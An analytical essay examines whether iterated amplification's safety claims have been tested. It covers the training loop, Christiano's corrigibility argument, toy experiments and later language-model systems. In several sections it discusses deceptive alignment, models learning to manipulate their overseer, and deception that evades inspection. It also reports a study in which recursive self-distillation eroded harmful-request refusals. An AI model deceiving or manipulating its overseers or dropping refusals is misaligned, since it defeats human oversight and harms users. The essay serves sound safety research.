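# Untested safety claims of iterated amplification

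## How iterated amplification works and why it is said to be safe

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed way of training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for any person to demonstrate or judge. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. A training step then teaches the model to produce the same final answer by itself, and the cycle repeats with the improved model as the person's assistant. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, set out the idea in essays from 2016 onwards. He hoped it would produce AI that is both capable and safe, in that the model would keep trying to do what its overseers want however capable it became. The published experiments measure whether the models answer correctly. A search of the literature up to December 2026 found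 no published test of Christiano's hope about safety, which is what "untested" means here.

Machine learning needs a training signal, a way to tell how well the model is doing. In a board game the rules supply this signal, and in photo labelling people do. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can show the model a good answer to such a task or reliably recognise one. Developers then tend to train on a substitute that is easy to collect, such as user satisfaction, and a strong learner that optimises hard for the substitute may fake good results or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

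Ajeya Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, described a trade-off between two kinds of training. A model that finds its own ways to score well can surpass human ability, but nobody can write down a score that covers everything people care about. A model trained to copy people is less risky but stays near the human level. Iterated amplification tries to get past that level by copying alone, improving what the model copies each time.

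### The loop

Write H for the overseer, the person who splits questions and combines answers (in experiments a program or another model sometimes takes this role), and X for the model. Amplify^H(X) is the composite system: H working with several copies of X. Faced with a question Q, H poses a subquestion Q₁ and gets back X's answer A₁, poses Q₂ and gets A₂, and carries on for a fixed number of steps k. H then writes the final answer A in the light of the subanswers. This is amplification. Distillation throws the subquestions away and trains X on the bare pairs (Q, A), until a single call to X gives roughly what H and k calls gave before. One amplification and one distillation make a round, so that

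Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify^H(Xₙ))

where Xₙ is the model after n rounds. H stays the same person throughout; only the assistants improve.

In practice, asking a person about every training example would cost too much, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to predict H's decisions, and use H′ to generate the data from which X learns. The system therefore contains two learned imitators, H′ and X, though people usually mention only one when arguing that it is safe.

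The paper gives a hypothetical example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Suppose the overseer is a city planner, and a model X₀ has already learned, by copying the planner, to answer small questions such as what a comparable line cost to build elsewhere or how often the buses on one route run late.

In the first round, the planner takes a medium-sized question, "Which design costs less in total?", which is too big for X₀ to answer well in a single call. The planner asks X₀ about construction costs, then maintenance, then the disruption while the streets are dug up. Given the three short answers, the planner decides how to weigh money spent now against money spent in twenty years, and writes a conclusion. Thousands of medium-sized questions answered this way become the training data for X₁, which can compare total costs in a single call.

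In the second round the planner takes up the original question of which design is better. The subquestions are now larger, and ask which design costs less, which serves riders better, and what could go wrong with each. X₁ answers each of them in one call, where the planner needed three calls and some thought a round earlier. The planner still has to decide how much money a more reliable service for a few badly connected districts is worth. Distillation then produces X₂, which answers the original question directly. Written out in full, the second-round answer comes from a tree with the original question at the root, three questions beneath it and nine small ones at the leaves, although nobody ever ran the whole tree at once.

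The splitting can be inefficient, because any improvement over a single copy of X gives X something to learn from. The planner's value judgements enter the training data along with the facts. Christiano and colleagues intend this, because they want X to learn what counts as a good answer while it learns to give one. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, trained in a similar loop, with a slow search through possible moves in place of the planner. However, the rules of Go determine who won, and iterated amplification has no comparable standard outside the loop.

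If the loop ran forever with perfect imitation, it would approach an ideal called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, defines it through a man called Hugh, who owns a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults further copies, in a tree that may be infinitely deep. Evan Hubinger (2020) points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that training would reach this ideal only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited time, so HCH is best read as the target of training. A reader asked Christiano what a limited version could do with ten levels of people, each working for one day and putting ten questions to the level below. The total is about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this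 version might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The same reader noticed that the definition can have several solutions, including one in which HCH returns a message that brainwashes whoever reads it into passing on the same message. Christiano agreed that this can happen when questions lead back to themselves, and that somebody would have to exclude the bad solutions.

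### The safety argument

Christiano uses "aligned" in a narrow sense. A system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An aligned assistant may still misread an instruction or get the maintenance costs wrong, and these are failures of capability, of what the system is able to do. The claim for iterated amplification is that capability rises from round to round while alignment stays put, and the argument for it has the form of a mathematical induction:

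1. The starting point is aligned: H is, and X₀ copies H closely enough to be aligned too.
2. If Xₙ is aligned, then so is Amplify^H(Xₙ).
3. If Amplify^H(Xₙ) is aligned, then so is Xₙ₊₁, the model that distillation makes from it.

It follows that every later model is aligned, however capable.

There are reasons to find the second and third premises plausible. In amplification, Cotra argues, each copy of the model goes on acting as a human assistant would, on a task a human assistant might get, and the person remains in charge of combining their work. In distillation, the hope is that narrow training methods such as imitation add no new behaviour. The teacher, a person with many copies of the model, is also stronger than the pupil and so better placed to notice problems. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, summarise this argument by saying that any capability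 and behaviour in the stronger AI "originates from human supervision".

That claim would settle most of the argument if it were literally true, but it fits poorly with how developers now build models. Dung and Mai themselves note that iterated amplification assumes a system that learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas current models acquire most of their abilities beforehand, in pretraining. A model that already knows a great deal when amplification begins did not get that knowledge from H, so the first premise needs a separate defence.

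It is also not obvious that alignment can pass from one round to the next. A weak model may behave well only because it has few ways of behaving badly. The inductive argument holds only if "aligned" also covers how a model behaves when it helps build and check a stronger successor, which requires much more than ordinary good behaviour.

Christiano responds by carrying a different property, corrigibility, through the induction. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls a system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix it if not, keeps them informed, leaves them in effective control, and works to preserve these conditions. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), a retrospective post on his programme, explains in everyday terms that such systems would not lie to their supervisors, because their supervisors would not want them to.

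The advantage is that small mistakes can be corrected instead of passed on. Suppose X₁ gives too little weight to people who travel at night. If the loop only copies values, the next model inherits the slant and may add one of its own. A corrigible X₁ has the same slant, but it reports how it weighed things and accepts the planner's correction, since even a rough picture of what the planner wants includes the planner's wish to have errors in that picture corrected. Christiano therefore describes a "broad basin of attraction", in which systems that start close enough to corrigible should move towards acceptable behaviour. The builders then do not have to hit an exact target and hold it through every round. This is a large part of why he is optimistic about amplification, and he says it is what makes the induction coherent.

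Christiano calls the essay's reasoning "not at all formal" and gives roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that is useful in the analysis. He also grants that learned corrigibility can fail like anything else a model learns, for instance on unfamiliar inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a system that seemed corrigible while it was weaker than people might behave in extreme ways once it applied the same principle with greater intelligence. Christiano replies that corrigibility would be part of how the system reasons, not a principle it looks up and reconsiders. The two disagree about what training will produce, and neither can prove his view by argument alone.

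### Four questions of fact

The same holds for each premise of the induction. Whether the starting point is aligned depends on who the overseer is. Hubinger argues that even in the ideal limit, the alignment of HCH depends heavily on which people are in the tree and how they answer. Whether amplification keeps a system aligned depends on how the pieces interact. A group can go wrong even if none of its members is bad, for example if the subquestions add up to a search for the action whose outcome looks best to H, and H misjudges some outcomes.

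Distillation raises two issues, which Hubinger calls outer alignment (whether the training target is something people would want) and inner alignment (whether the trained model adopts that target or only produces matching answers during training). The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, criticized other parts of the argument but not distillation, because whether it works is "more an empirical fact than a theoretical one". Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that safe models became less safe over repeated rounds of a related procedure that does not split questions.

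The first question is whether distillation preserves alignment. The inductive argument for safety assumes that it does in every round, so a single failure would invalidate the argument.

The premises also have to hold on every input, including text written to make a copy of the model misbehave. A subanswer could pass such text up to copies that never saw the original input, and it is an open question whether splitting questions contains hostile inputs or spreads them. Christiano proposed security amplification to make it harder to find inputs that make the whole group misbehave than inputs that make one copy misbehave.

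Ordinary mistakes could also break the induction, which needs its steps to hold every time. Even if a model is aligned on nearly all questions, each level of the tree and each round of training can add exceptions. These errors may compound, or checking among several copies, which Christiano calls reliability amplification, may remove them faster than they arise. It is unclear whether any of this holds when H is a real person with limited time and patience who sees only a small piece of the problem.

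*Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that Christiano's approach was doomed, and listed six ways it might be. Some important thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person but also impossible to split safely, in which case security amplification may be impossible too. Amplification may need the deeper theory of cognition that it was supposed to do without. Some errors may grow under amplification with no easy way to control them. Corrigibility may be incoherent, hard to learn, or lost along the way. Worst-case guarantees may be unattainable. Finally, the overseer may be unable to tell what the model is doing, even if amplification works well.

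The list covers all four questions. In its entry on growing errors, Christiano acknowledged that this problem might be predictably hard to settle in advance by theory and experiment. The prizes went to written arguments. Wei Dai won $5,000 for his points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces, and a commenter won $3,000 for arguing that security amplification is harder than it looks. Another commenter doubted that even one round would preserve alignment in extreme situations, because those are hard to test. Christiano answered that his main concern was whether the system stayed corrigible in such situations, and that he was "even less confident" about avoiding catastrophic failures on unfamiliar inputs than about corrigibility being easy to learn.

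Later that year, the first experiments showed that the loop can teach a model to solve problems without ever seeing correct answers to them. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presented this as a possible "scalable approach to AI safety", but stated that the work covered only toy algorithmic tasks and that no human had yet supplied the training signal. The result matters because the loop would be useless if it could not learn, but it shows capability, not alignment. Two models could both get 95 per cent of cost comparisons right, with one making mistakes where the data are thin and the other where a mistake favours a particular contractor and the planner is unlikely to check. They would score the same on a test of accuracy, although only the second has an alignment problem. On a toy task even this difference disappears, because a program splits up the shortest-path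 problem and the model's only job is to find the shortest path.

Improving scores may even make alignment worse. Christiano writes in his essay on HCH that the more guarded the human is, the less capable the system becomes and the more likely it is to reflect that person's interests. A planner who uses only the subanswers they understand will get a weaker assistant than one who accepts everything, so a benchmark that counts right answers will tend to favour the less careful planner.

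## What the implementations measured

To test whether the loop could learn at all, Christiano and colleagues chose five problems that ordinary programs already solve, so they could check the answers. In each problem, the model X receives a block of facts, called the context, and answers questions about it.

### Five tasks and a program as overseer

The tasks are listed here with the number of times training had to consult the overseer H:

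- Permutation powering (7,000 calls). A permutation σ rearranges 64 elements, and X has to say where an element x ends up after k rearrangements, for k below 64.
- Sequential assignments (6,000 calls). The context defines 64 variables, some as plain numbers and others as a function of two earlier variables. X has to give the value of one of them.
- Wildcard search (10,000 calls). A function assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six bits, and X has to add up its values over all strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1**`.
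- Union find (20,000 calls). The context is a set of separate trees covering 64 points, with one labelled point in each tree. X has to name the label of the tree that contains x.
- Shortest path (24,000 calls). There are 64 points and 128 one-way links between them, and X has to say how many steps it takes to get from one point to another.

In these experiments, H is a hand-coded program that is never given the whole context. It can pass X a subquestion or look up a single fact, such as where σ sends one element, and these lookups are always correct.

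Permutation powering has the simplest decomposition, with one rule for even powers and one for odd powers:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

If a permutation σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1, H can find σ¹³(1) with two calls to X and one lookup. Thirteen is 2 × 6 + 1, so H asks X for σ⁶(1) and gets 3, asks for σ⁶(3) and gets 5, then looks up σ(5) and returns 2. The question and the answer 2 go into the training data, and X learns to give that answer in one call. X learned σ⁶ earlier in the same way, from pairs of calls for σ³, and it learned σ³ from three lookups that H can do alone. Running the whole recursion would take thirteen lookups for σ¹³ and sixty-three for σ⁶³, but during training H breaks each question down only once and X answers the smaller questions directly.

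Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers sampled questions with help from X, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′, the overseer's learned stand-in, trains on these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X.
4. X trains on the questions and final answers that the third process produces.

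H′ only has to learn how to split a question and combine the subanswers, which takes far fewer examples than learning the whole task. The subanswers it receives change as X improves, so Christiano and colleagues keep training it throughout. They also have H′ consult an average of X's recent versions instead of the newest, because early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

This set-up differs from the loop in the inductive argument in two ways. The processes overlap instead of running in separate rounds, so nobody could inspect one model before it helps to train the next. X also starts by answering at random, whereas the first premise of the induction is that the starting model copies H closely enough to be aligned. In addition, X can learn what H cares about only to the extent that H′ has learned it, and learning it is easy for H′ when H is a short program but may be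 much harder when H is a person.

### What the 2018 results established

X came close to the accuracy of a model trained directly on the true answers, learning at worst somewhat more slowly. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question, because the system has to produce its own training answers, but it needed less supervision. It used 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, while training on true answers took tens of millions of labelled examples. These counts are not directly comparable, since a label is the finished answer to a hard question and a call to H only asks how to split a question or combine some answers. The method is designed to use this difference, which Christiano and colleagues also expect to hold for realistic tasks. They expect those tasks to require many more calls, since H′ might have to be a good language model.

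Accuracy on permutation powering improved one level at a time. The amplified system soon became almost perfect at squares and cubes, which need no help from X, and X then caught up. The same happened with each higher range of powers, up to those between 32 and 63. X was always a little less accurate than the system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than X had been one level down, because it needs several correct answers from X to get one right. The problems also grew during training, from 8 elements to 64, increasing in size whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of its training answers. Accuracy dropped after each increase and then recovered. Training on true answers also needed this gradual build-up.

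The experiments are good evidence that such training can be stable. This was not obvious beforehand, because X starts out useless, the target keeps changing, and the system gets no signal from outside the loop when it goes wrong.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, chiefly that an algorithm replaced the human. They write that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy splits people would come up with. They tested only problems that a program can check, whereas the method is meant for problems that a program can't. X learned by imitation, but they suspect that many important applications would train it to maximise a learned reward. Finally, the training questions have to include every kind of subquestion that H might ask. They could arrange this in permutation powering by choosing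 the exponents carefully, but in a realistic setting the designer would have to work out the right mix.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" leaves removing its simplifications to future work, which would test whether the method is useful on complex tasks. That would still be a test of capability rather than safety. OpenAI said at the time that it planned to involve real people, and it later did so in a related method for summarising books.

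### Why a toy task cannot show misalignment

Suppose X wrongly answers 4 when H asks for σ⁶(1). H can't detect the error, so it uses the 4 in the next step and probably returns a wrong result. X may have learned the permutation badly or, in some far-fetched sense, may be pursuing its own aim. No measurement on this task could distinguish these explanations, because both produce the same wrong symbol.

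Alignment in Christiano's sense cannot differ from accuracy here. It could if the overseer wanted something that the score left out, or if a model could win approval for an answer that the overseer would reject on a closer look, but the program H has no preferences and cannot be flattered. Its rules for combining answers are exact, so a perfect imitation of the ideal system would always be right, and H makes no judgement like the city planner's about how much a reliable bus service is worth. X answers in a few symbols, so it cannot explain itself, leave out an awkward fact or accept a correction, which are the behaviours that corrigibility is about.

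The shortest-path program checks some of X's work. If X names a first step that is not next to the starting point, H returns a question mark instead of a distance. This check catches invalid first steps but doesn't distinguish between their causes.

Christiano and colleagues point out that X may solve a task quite differently from the way H splits it, and it could pick up a shortcut that works on the training questions but fails elsewhere. This is the closest the toy tasks come to Hubinger's problem of inner alignment. Such a shortcut could easily go unnoticed because Christiano and colleagues tested X on new questions of the same sizes as those in training. Less familiar questions might expose it, but only as more wrong answers, which would look just like ordinary poor generalisation. A later study that used the 2018 code to examine failures by the overseer is informative about errors but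 has the same limit.

So the safety premises would be in the same position if X had scored 100 per cent or 50 per cent.

### Language models trained under the same name

Since 2025, at least two groups have said they train language models with iterated distillation and amplification. Language models can flatter, conceal and refuse, so an alignment test would be meaningful on these systems.

The first group is Deep Cogito, a company in San Francisco. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters and called IDA an "alignment strategy". The model card for the 14-billion-parameter model, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 preview*, uses the same phrase. The company started from pretrained Llama and Qwen models. Its amplification step uses more computation on a question, with techniques similar to reasoning in writing before answering, checking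 the answer or drawing several responses. Distillation then trains the model to do as well without the extra computation.

Deep Cogito's description includes no H, which the company presents as an advantage because the model is then not limited by an overseer's intelligence. But in Christiano's argument, alignment comes from the overseer. If the model instead improves by thinking longer and imitating itself, the argument can rest only on whatever dispositions the pretrained model already had. Deep Cogito also says it uses the method in all domains, including those without checkable answers, but it does not explain how it chooses which of several responses the model should learn from there.

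Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the approach to models of up to 671 billion parameters. For the largest, the company trained the reasoning itself as well as the final answer, and reported reasoning chains 60 per cent shorter than those of a comparable DeepSeek model. Shorter chains are more efficient, but they may also make oversight harder, since a person who wants to know how the model reached an answer has less to read. Deep Cogito does say that superhuman systems will need reliable supervision, but its results are capability benchmarks. *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) no longer mentions IDA and again reports benchmarks and the number of tokens used.

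The second group, Jha, Paudel and colleagues (2026), built a 32-billion-parameter model for tasks that involve using software tools. Their paper, *SAGE-32B*, abbreviates the method as IDA and cites the 2018 paper, but the method works quite differently. A teacher model from DeepSeek produces examples by working through multi-step computer tasks. When the student model fails a task, the teacher writes a critique and a corrected attempt, and the student trains on them. The teacher is another company's model rather than a person working with copies of the student, so the student may take on that model's aims along with its skills.

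Jha and colleagues at least isolate the effect of the training. Success on the command-line part of AgentBench, a test of tool use, was 64.2 per cent with it and 48.0 per cent without it. Deep Cogito compares its models only with those of other companies, so it is hard to tell how much the loop contributed to the scores.

For safety, Jha and colleagues also marked any run that included a dangerous command as a bad example, and they used a final training stage to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. These measures are additions to the loop, so their success would not show that the loop itself preserves anything. As evidence, they print two refusals by the finished model, one of them to a request to erase an entire file system, but they give no refusal rates from before and after training. They write that the model will execute commands that its sandbox permits, which leaves much of the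 safety to the sandbox. They use "alignment tax" to mean the mathematical ability that the model lost while learning strict formats for tool calls.

Two further studies from late 2026 do not call their methods IDA but come closer to its structure, because they split tasks into parts. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, name iterated amplification as a close precedent. Their loop follows the same steps, with a rule combining the subanswers in place of an overseer. They also work out when this should help. The combined answer is more accurate than the model's own direct answer whenever

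ε + ξ < ρ

where ε is the chance that at least one subanswer is wrong, ξ is the chance that the rule gives a wrong result even from correct subanswers, and ρ is the model's error rate on the whole question. This makes precise the 2018 assumption that a group of copies can do better than one. In their experiments with language models, on questions that need several facts and on chains of text-processing commands, training on combined answers helped a good deal, while training on the model's direct answers made little difference. Either a fixed procedure or existing annotations supplied the splits, so nobody had to decide how to divide a problem.

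Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, also let the model divide up the work. Copies of one 27-billion-parameter model take on different roles in a research task, and the model designs the team, judges the results and revises the design. It then produces 18 attempts at each task under the best design, ranks them and trains on up to 15. After two cycles, two stronger models from outside the loop preferred its work to that of the starting model in 69.9 per cent of comparisons, up from 53.9 per cent after one. Its own verdicts agreed with theirs 93 per cent of the time, up from 73. This agreement is a useful check on the model's judgement of research quality, but it does not show whether the model would report a flaw in its own work that the outside judges had missed. A model that chooses its own training data could also pass on a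 preference that nobody asked for.

| Work | Overseer | Rounds | What was scored | Alignment before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2018) | Hand-coded program, imitated by H′ | Continuous training, no separate rounds | Accuracy on five algorithmic tasks | None found |
| Deep Cogito, v1 (2025) | None named; the model with extra computation | Not stated | Capability benchmarks, tool calling | None found |
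| Deep Cogito, v2 (2025) | None named; the model's own reasoning | Not stated | Capability benchmarks, length of reasoning | None found |
| Jha and colleagues (2026) | Teacher model from DeepSeek | Not stated | Reasoning and tool-use benchmarks | None found; two sample refusals afterwards |
| Shin and colleagues (2026) | Supplied splits and fixed combination rules | 3 to 12 | Accuracy | None found |
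| Lee and colleagues (2026) | The model itself | 2 | Research and coding benchmarks, outside judges' preferences | None found |

No system in the table has a person splitting questions and combining answers. The developers who use the name IDA do not say how many rounds they ran, so outsiders cannot relate changes in behaviour to the number of rounds. Nobody measured, both before the first round and after the last, whether a model was honest with its overseers or accepted their correction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored refusals before and after their loop, which had no question splitting, so at least one simple measurement of this kind is practical.

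Good benchmark results can also hide a problem. Shin and colleagues trained a small model to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. They labeled long strings by joining two shorter ones and taking the longer of the two runs, which misses any run that crosses the join. Overall accuracy stayed high as the strings grew to 83 symbols, but when the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either half, the model was almost always wrong. Filtering out the bad labels did not help, because no correct examples of such runs replaced them. Shin and colleagues also prove that if the missing cases are rare, a model that always fails on them can still fit its training labels almost perfectly. This example shows a gap in ability, but a model that acted against its overseer's wishes only in rare situations could have an equally good average.

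## Does alignment survive the distillation step?

Shin and colleagues' string-counting model fitted nearly all of its training answers but still failed on one rare kind of question. Similarly, distillation might not preserve alignment even when every training answer is right. The third premise of the induction is that if the amplified system Amplify^H(Xₙ) is aligned, so is Xₙ₊₁, but training only makes their answers roughly agree on questions like those in the training set. The premise follows only if a model that learns an aligned system's answers also learns to pursue the same goals.

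No published test of this premise was found. A direct test would measure the alignment of an amplified system and then, in the same way, of the model distilled from it. Several studies from 2026 come close. They train language models on their own answers, or on those of a closely related model, and then check how the trained models behave.

### Answers and aims

Suppose the city planner and several copies of X₁ have answered ten thousand questions about transit designs, and X₂ has learned to match the answers. X₂ may have learned to weigh cost against reliability as the planner does, or it may have learned to pick the design with the lower cost per passenger, which is nearly always the planner's choice. The two rules give the same answers until somebody asks about a line to a few badly connected districts, where the planner would accept a higher cost. If the training set has hardly any such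 questions, both versions of X₂ have almost the same training loss, so distillation gives no reason to expect one over the other.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post based on research at OpenAI, describes the general worry that a model could perform well in training but still behave unacceptably on some input once it is in use.

The student may also reach its answers by a different route, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged of X. This matters for safety because the argument that the amplified system is aligned relies on a person being able to read its steps, and on each step being something a human assistant might do with the planner in charge. X₂'s training doesn't require it to go through those steps internally.

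Hubinger also points out that the student must compress what the whole tree did to run on little enough compute to be useful, and that a student that compresses very well could become more capable than the system it imitated. The argument that the teacher is always stronger than the student, and so well placed to notice problems, would then fail.

In Hubinger's terms, amplification addresses only outer alignment. He thinks there is a reasonable hope of making its training target, HCH, safe, because the people in the tree do all the thinking and can be chosen and instructed. Inner alignment remains an open problem. It could fail through what he calls deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues a different goal and matches HCH's answers only during training.

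Hubinger proposes that whenever the training target changes, the human overseer and copies of the model inspect the model, using interpretability tools and inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception as it begins, since a model that is already deceptive might hide it. Even an inspector stronger than the model could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Hubinger suggests that it might be easier to check for a simpler property that rules deception out, which is that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the target, and not by what the output will bring about. In another version of the proposal, the training objective includes the inspectors' estimate of the chance of catastrophe alongside the imitation loss. I found no published implementation of iterated amplification that includes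 either kind of inspection.

A defender of plain distillation could reply that imitation creates no pressure towards bad aims, because the training objective rewards only closeness to an aligned teacher and a hidden aim earns the student nothing. This is probably a good reason to prefer imitation to training on the consequences of actions. However, an objective that does not favour bad aims may still fail to remove one the model already had, for instance from pretraining, and small accidental changes may not cancel out over many rounds.

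### Aligned over what range?

Armstrong's main criticism in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, that alignment is nearly always conditional, affects what it would mean for distillation to succeed. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. If the same filter gains control of the mail server, it may no longer be aligned, although nothing inside it has changed.

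Write Tₙ for the tasks that Xₙ attempts and Pₙ for the courses of action open to it. Armstrong agrees that some process could probably guarantee the following:

If Xₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, then Xₙ₊₁ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ.

However, the method needs Xₙ₊₁ to be aligned on Tₙ₊₁ using Pₙ₊₁, because each new round is meant to handle larger tasks with more options. In the planner's case, X₁ compares costs and X₂ recommends a design. Evidence that X₂ still compares costs honestly does not show that it recommends designs honestly.

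The induction answers part of the objection, because amplification, not distillation, is supposed to extend the range. The planner and the copies of X₁ already deal with the larger question together, and if they do so in an aligned way, distillation only has to copy them on the questions they answered. This leaves a narrower claim, that Xₙ₊₁ is aligned on the range of questions from which its training set came. That claim doesn't cover questions that nobody thought to include. It also doesn't cover the change in Pₙ that distillation itself makes, because the distilled model finishes every answer without H (or H′, its learned stand-in), which the amplified system never does. Its owners can also run it faster, more often and in places where nobody reads the output.

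A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that each round is meant to pass on corrigibility, not values. If so, the same disposition might work for both small and large tasks. The commenter added that corrigibility's tolerance for error could turn out to be illusory on closer inspection, and Armstrong said that his attempts to make a strong form of corrigibility work had repeatedly failed.

Armstrong also describes how the loop can go wrong even if distillation copies the amplified system perfectly. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan, each with a different random seed, and stops as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to produce, as quickly as possible, plans that H likes. After a few such rounds, Armstrong expects the models to be very good at manipulating H, who by then depends on them for advice about whether anything is wrong. Checking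 for corrupted models does not clearly help, since it also selects for corrupted models that look uncorrupted. The effect depends on H choosing among finished answers, which the basic loop does not require. Lee and colleagues' loop has a mild form of this selection, because the model itself ranks attempts before they are used for training.

The claim that distillation preserves alignment is incomplete unless it specifies which questions and powers it covers. Most of the studies below measure behaviour on questions outside the training set, but none tests a student with wider powers than its teacher had.

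### Models that repeatedly learn from themselves

The result that looks worst for the premise comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who studied recursive self-distillation. One model plays both teacher and student. As teacher it receives a request x together with some extra text f, called the cue, and as student it receives only x. Training reduces the quantity

Σₜ KL( π(next token | x, f, answer so far) ‖ π(next token | x, answer so far) )

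where π gives the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), the sum runs over the positions t in an answer, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student thus learns to answer as it would have done with the cue in front of it. After each update, the changed student becomes the teacher for the next one.

This resembles amplification because in both, the teacher is the current model with something added, and training teaches the model to do without the addition. In amplification, the additions are the subanswers and H's judgement. Here the addition was a short phrase, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls".

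Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Phi-4 and Qwen3, on 20 harmful requests. Both models initially refused these requests or answered them safely every time, with or without the cue. The researchers then measured how often the trained models complied with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, none of which was among the 20. When the teacher wrote the training answers with "Excellent" as the cue, compliance rose from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4 and from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3. With the remark about owls as the cue, Phi-4's compliance reached up to 89 per cent. Compliance rose less when the student wrote the answers and the teacher only scored them, reaching between 47 and 57 per cent with "Excellent". The control cue, "Do not help with my request", reduced harmful behaviour or left it about the same.

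For each run, Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the stopping point where the model scored worst on safety while still writing coherently, so these numbers show how far the drift can go. The drift was quick, though, as the Qwen3 result came from the sixth pass over the 20 requests, or about 120 updates.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the 20 safe answers made the models slightly less compliant, and distilling from a teacher frozen in its original state did not make them more compliant. So compliance rose only when the model being trained also supplied the targets.

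The first round showed no warning signs. Adding the cues to a prompt did not make the original models more compliant, and the first training answers were all safe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, where refusal training seems to have much of its effect, and that repeated training magnifies the shift. They found the largest changes in those positions, but present the explanation as a hypothesis.

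Several variations gave similar results:

- A second model, playing an enthusiastic or a practical user, replaced the fixed cue. Its instructions were to give positive feedback and to accept refusals. Compliance in Qwen3 still rose from 31 to as much as 64 per cent.
- Harmless training requests were enough if Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose them with a procedure that predicts which ones will weaken refusals. Compliance then reached 83 per cent for Qwen3 and 70 per cent for Phi-4. Randomly chosen harmless requests had no such effect.
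- Larger models drifted further. Across the Qwen3 family, the increase grew with size, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 64 percentage points.

Scores on school mathematics and instruction following stayed the same throughout, so the capability benchmarks that implementers of iterated amplification report would not have shown any of this.

It is unclear how much this result implies for amplification, because it measures refusal of harmful requests, which is only loosely related to alignment in Christiano's sense. A model that helps a user plan an attack is doing what that user wants, but not what the developers who trained it to refuse want. If H stands for the developers, the loss of refusals is a loss of alignment, but it does not show whether the model would mislead H or resist correction.

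The loop also had no person to split requests into parts and read the answers, which is the part of amplification that is supposed to keep it safe. The simulated users followed instructions to praise refusals and, later, unsafe answers. A planner who found an attack plan among the subanswers would presumably reject it, but this protection is weaker if H′ has taken over most of the work, as it had in the 2018 experiments.

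In the textbook version of the loop, Amplify^H(Xₙ) stays fixed while Xₙ₊₁ learns from it, so a single round is like the safe frozen-teacher comparison. Christiano and colleagues ran overlapping processes, which is closer to the arrangement that failed. But the textbook loop still replaces its teacher after every round, and it is unknown whether developers could prevent the drift by running longer rounds or would only slow it down.

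Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) reached a calmer conclusion in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing, and they tested whether a trait grows when each model trains on the previous one's output. They first trained models on a small set of examples to give them one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and general misalignment. Each model then answered questions about everyday dilemmas, a fresh copy of the original model trained on those answers, and the cycle repeated. Another language model scored each generation from 1 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above the first generation's in the fourth cycle or later.

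Traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough training data, a mystical, effusive way of speaking persisted for at least 20 cycles without becoming stronger. Growth was rare and sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when the initial training set had 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When the models wrote free-standing documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials. Where traits grew, the writing usually became incoherent, and one model eventually produced mostly lucky emojis.

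The exception was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over another. Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answer as the better one and the original model's as the worse. When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, and the text lost less coherence. Growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

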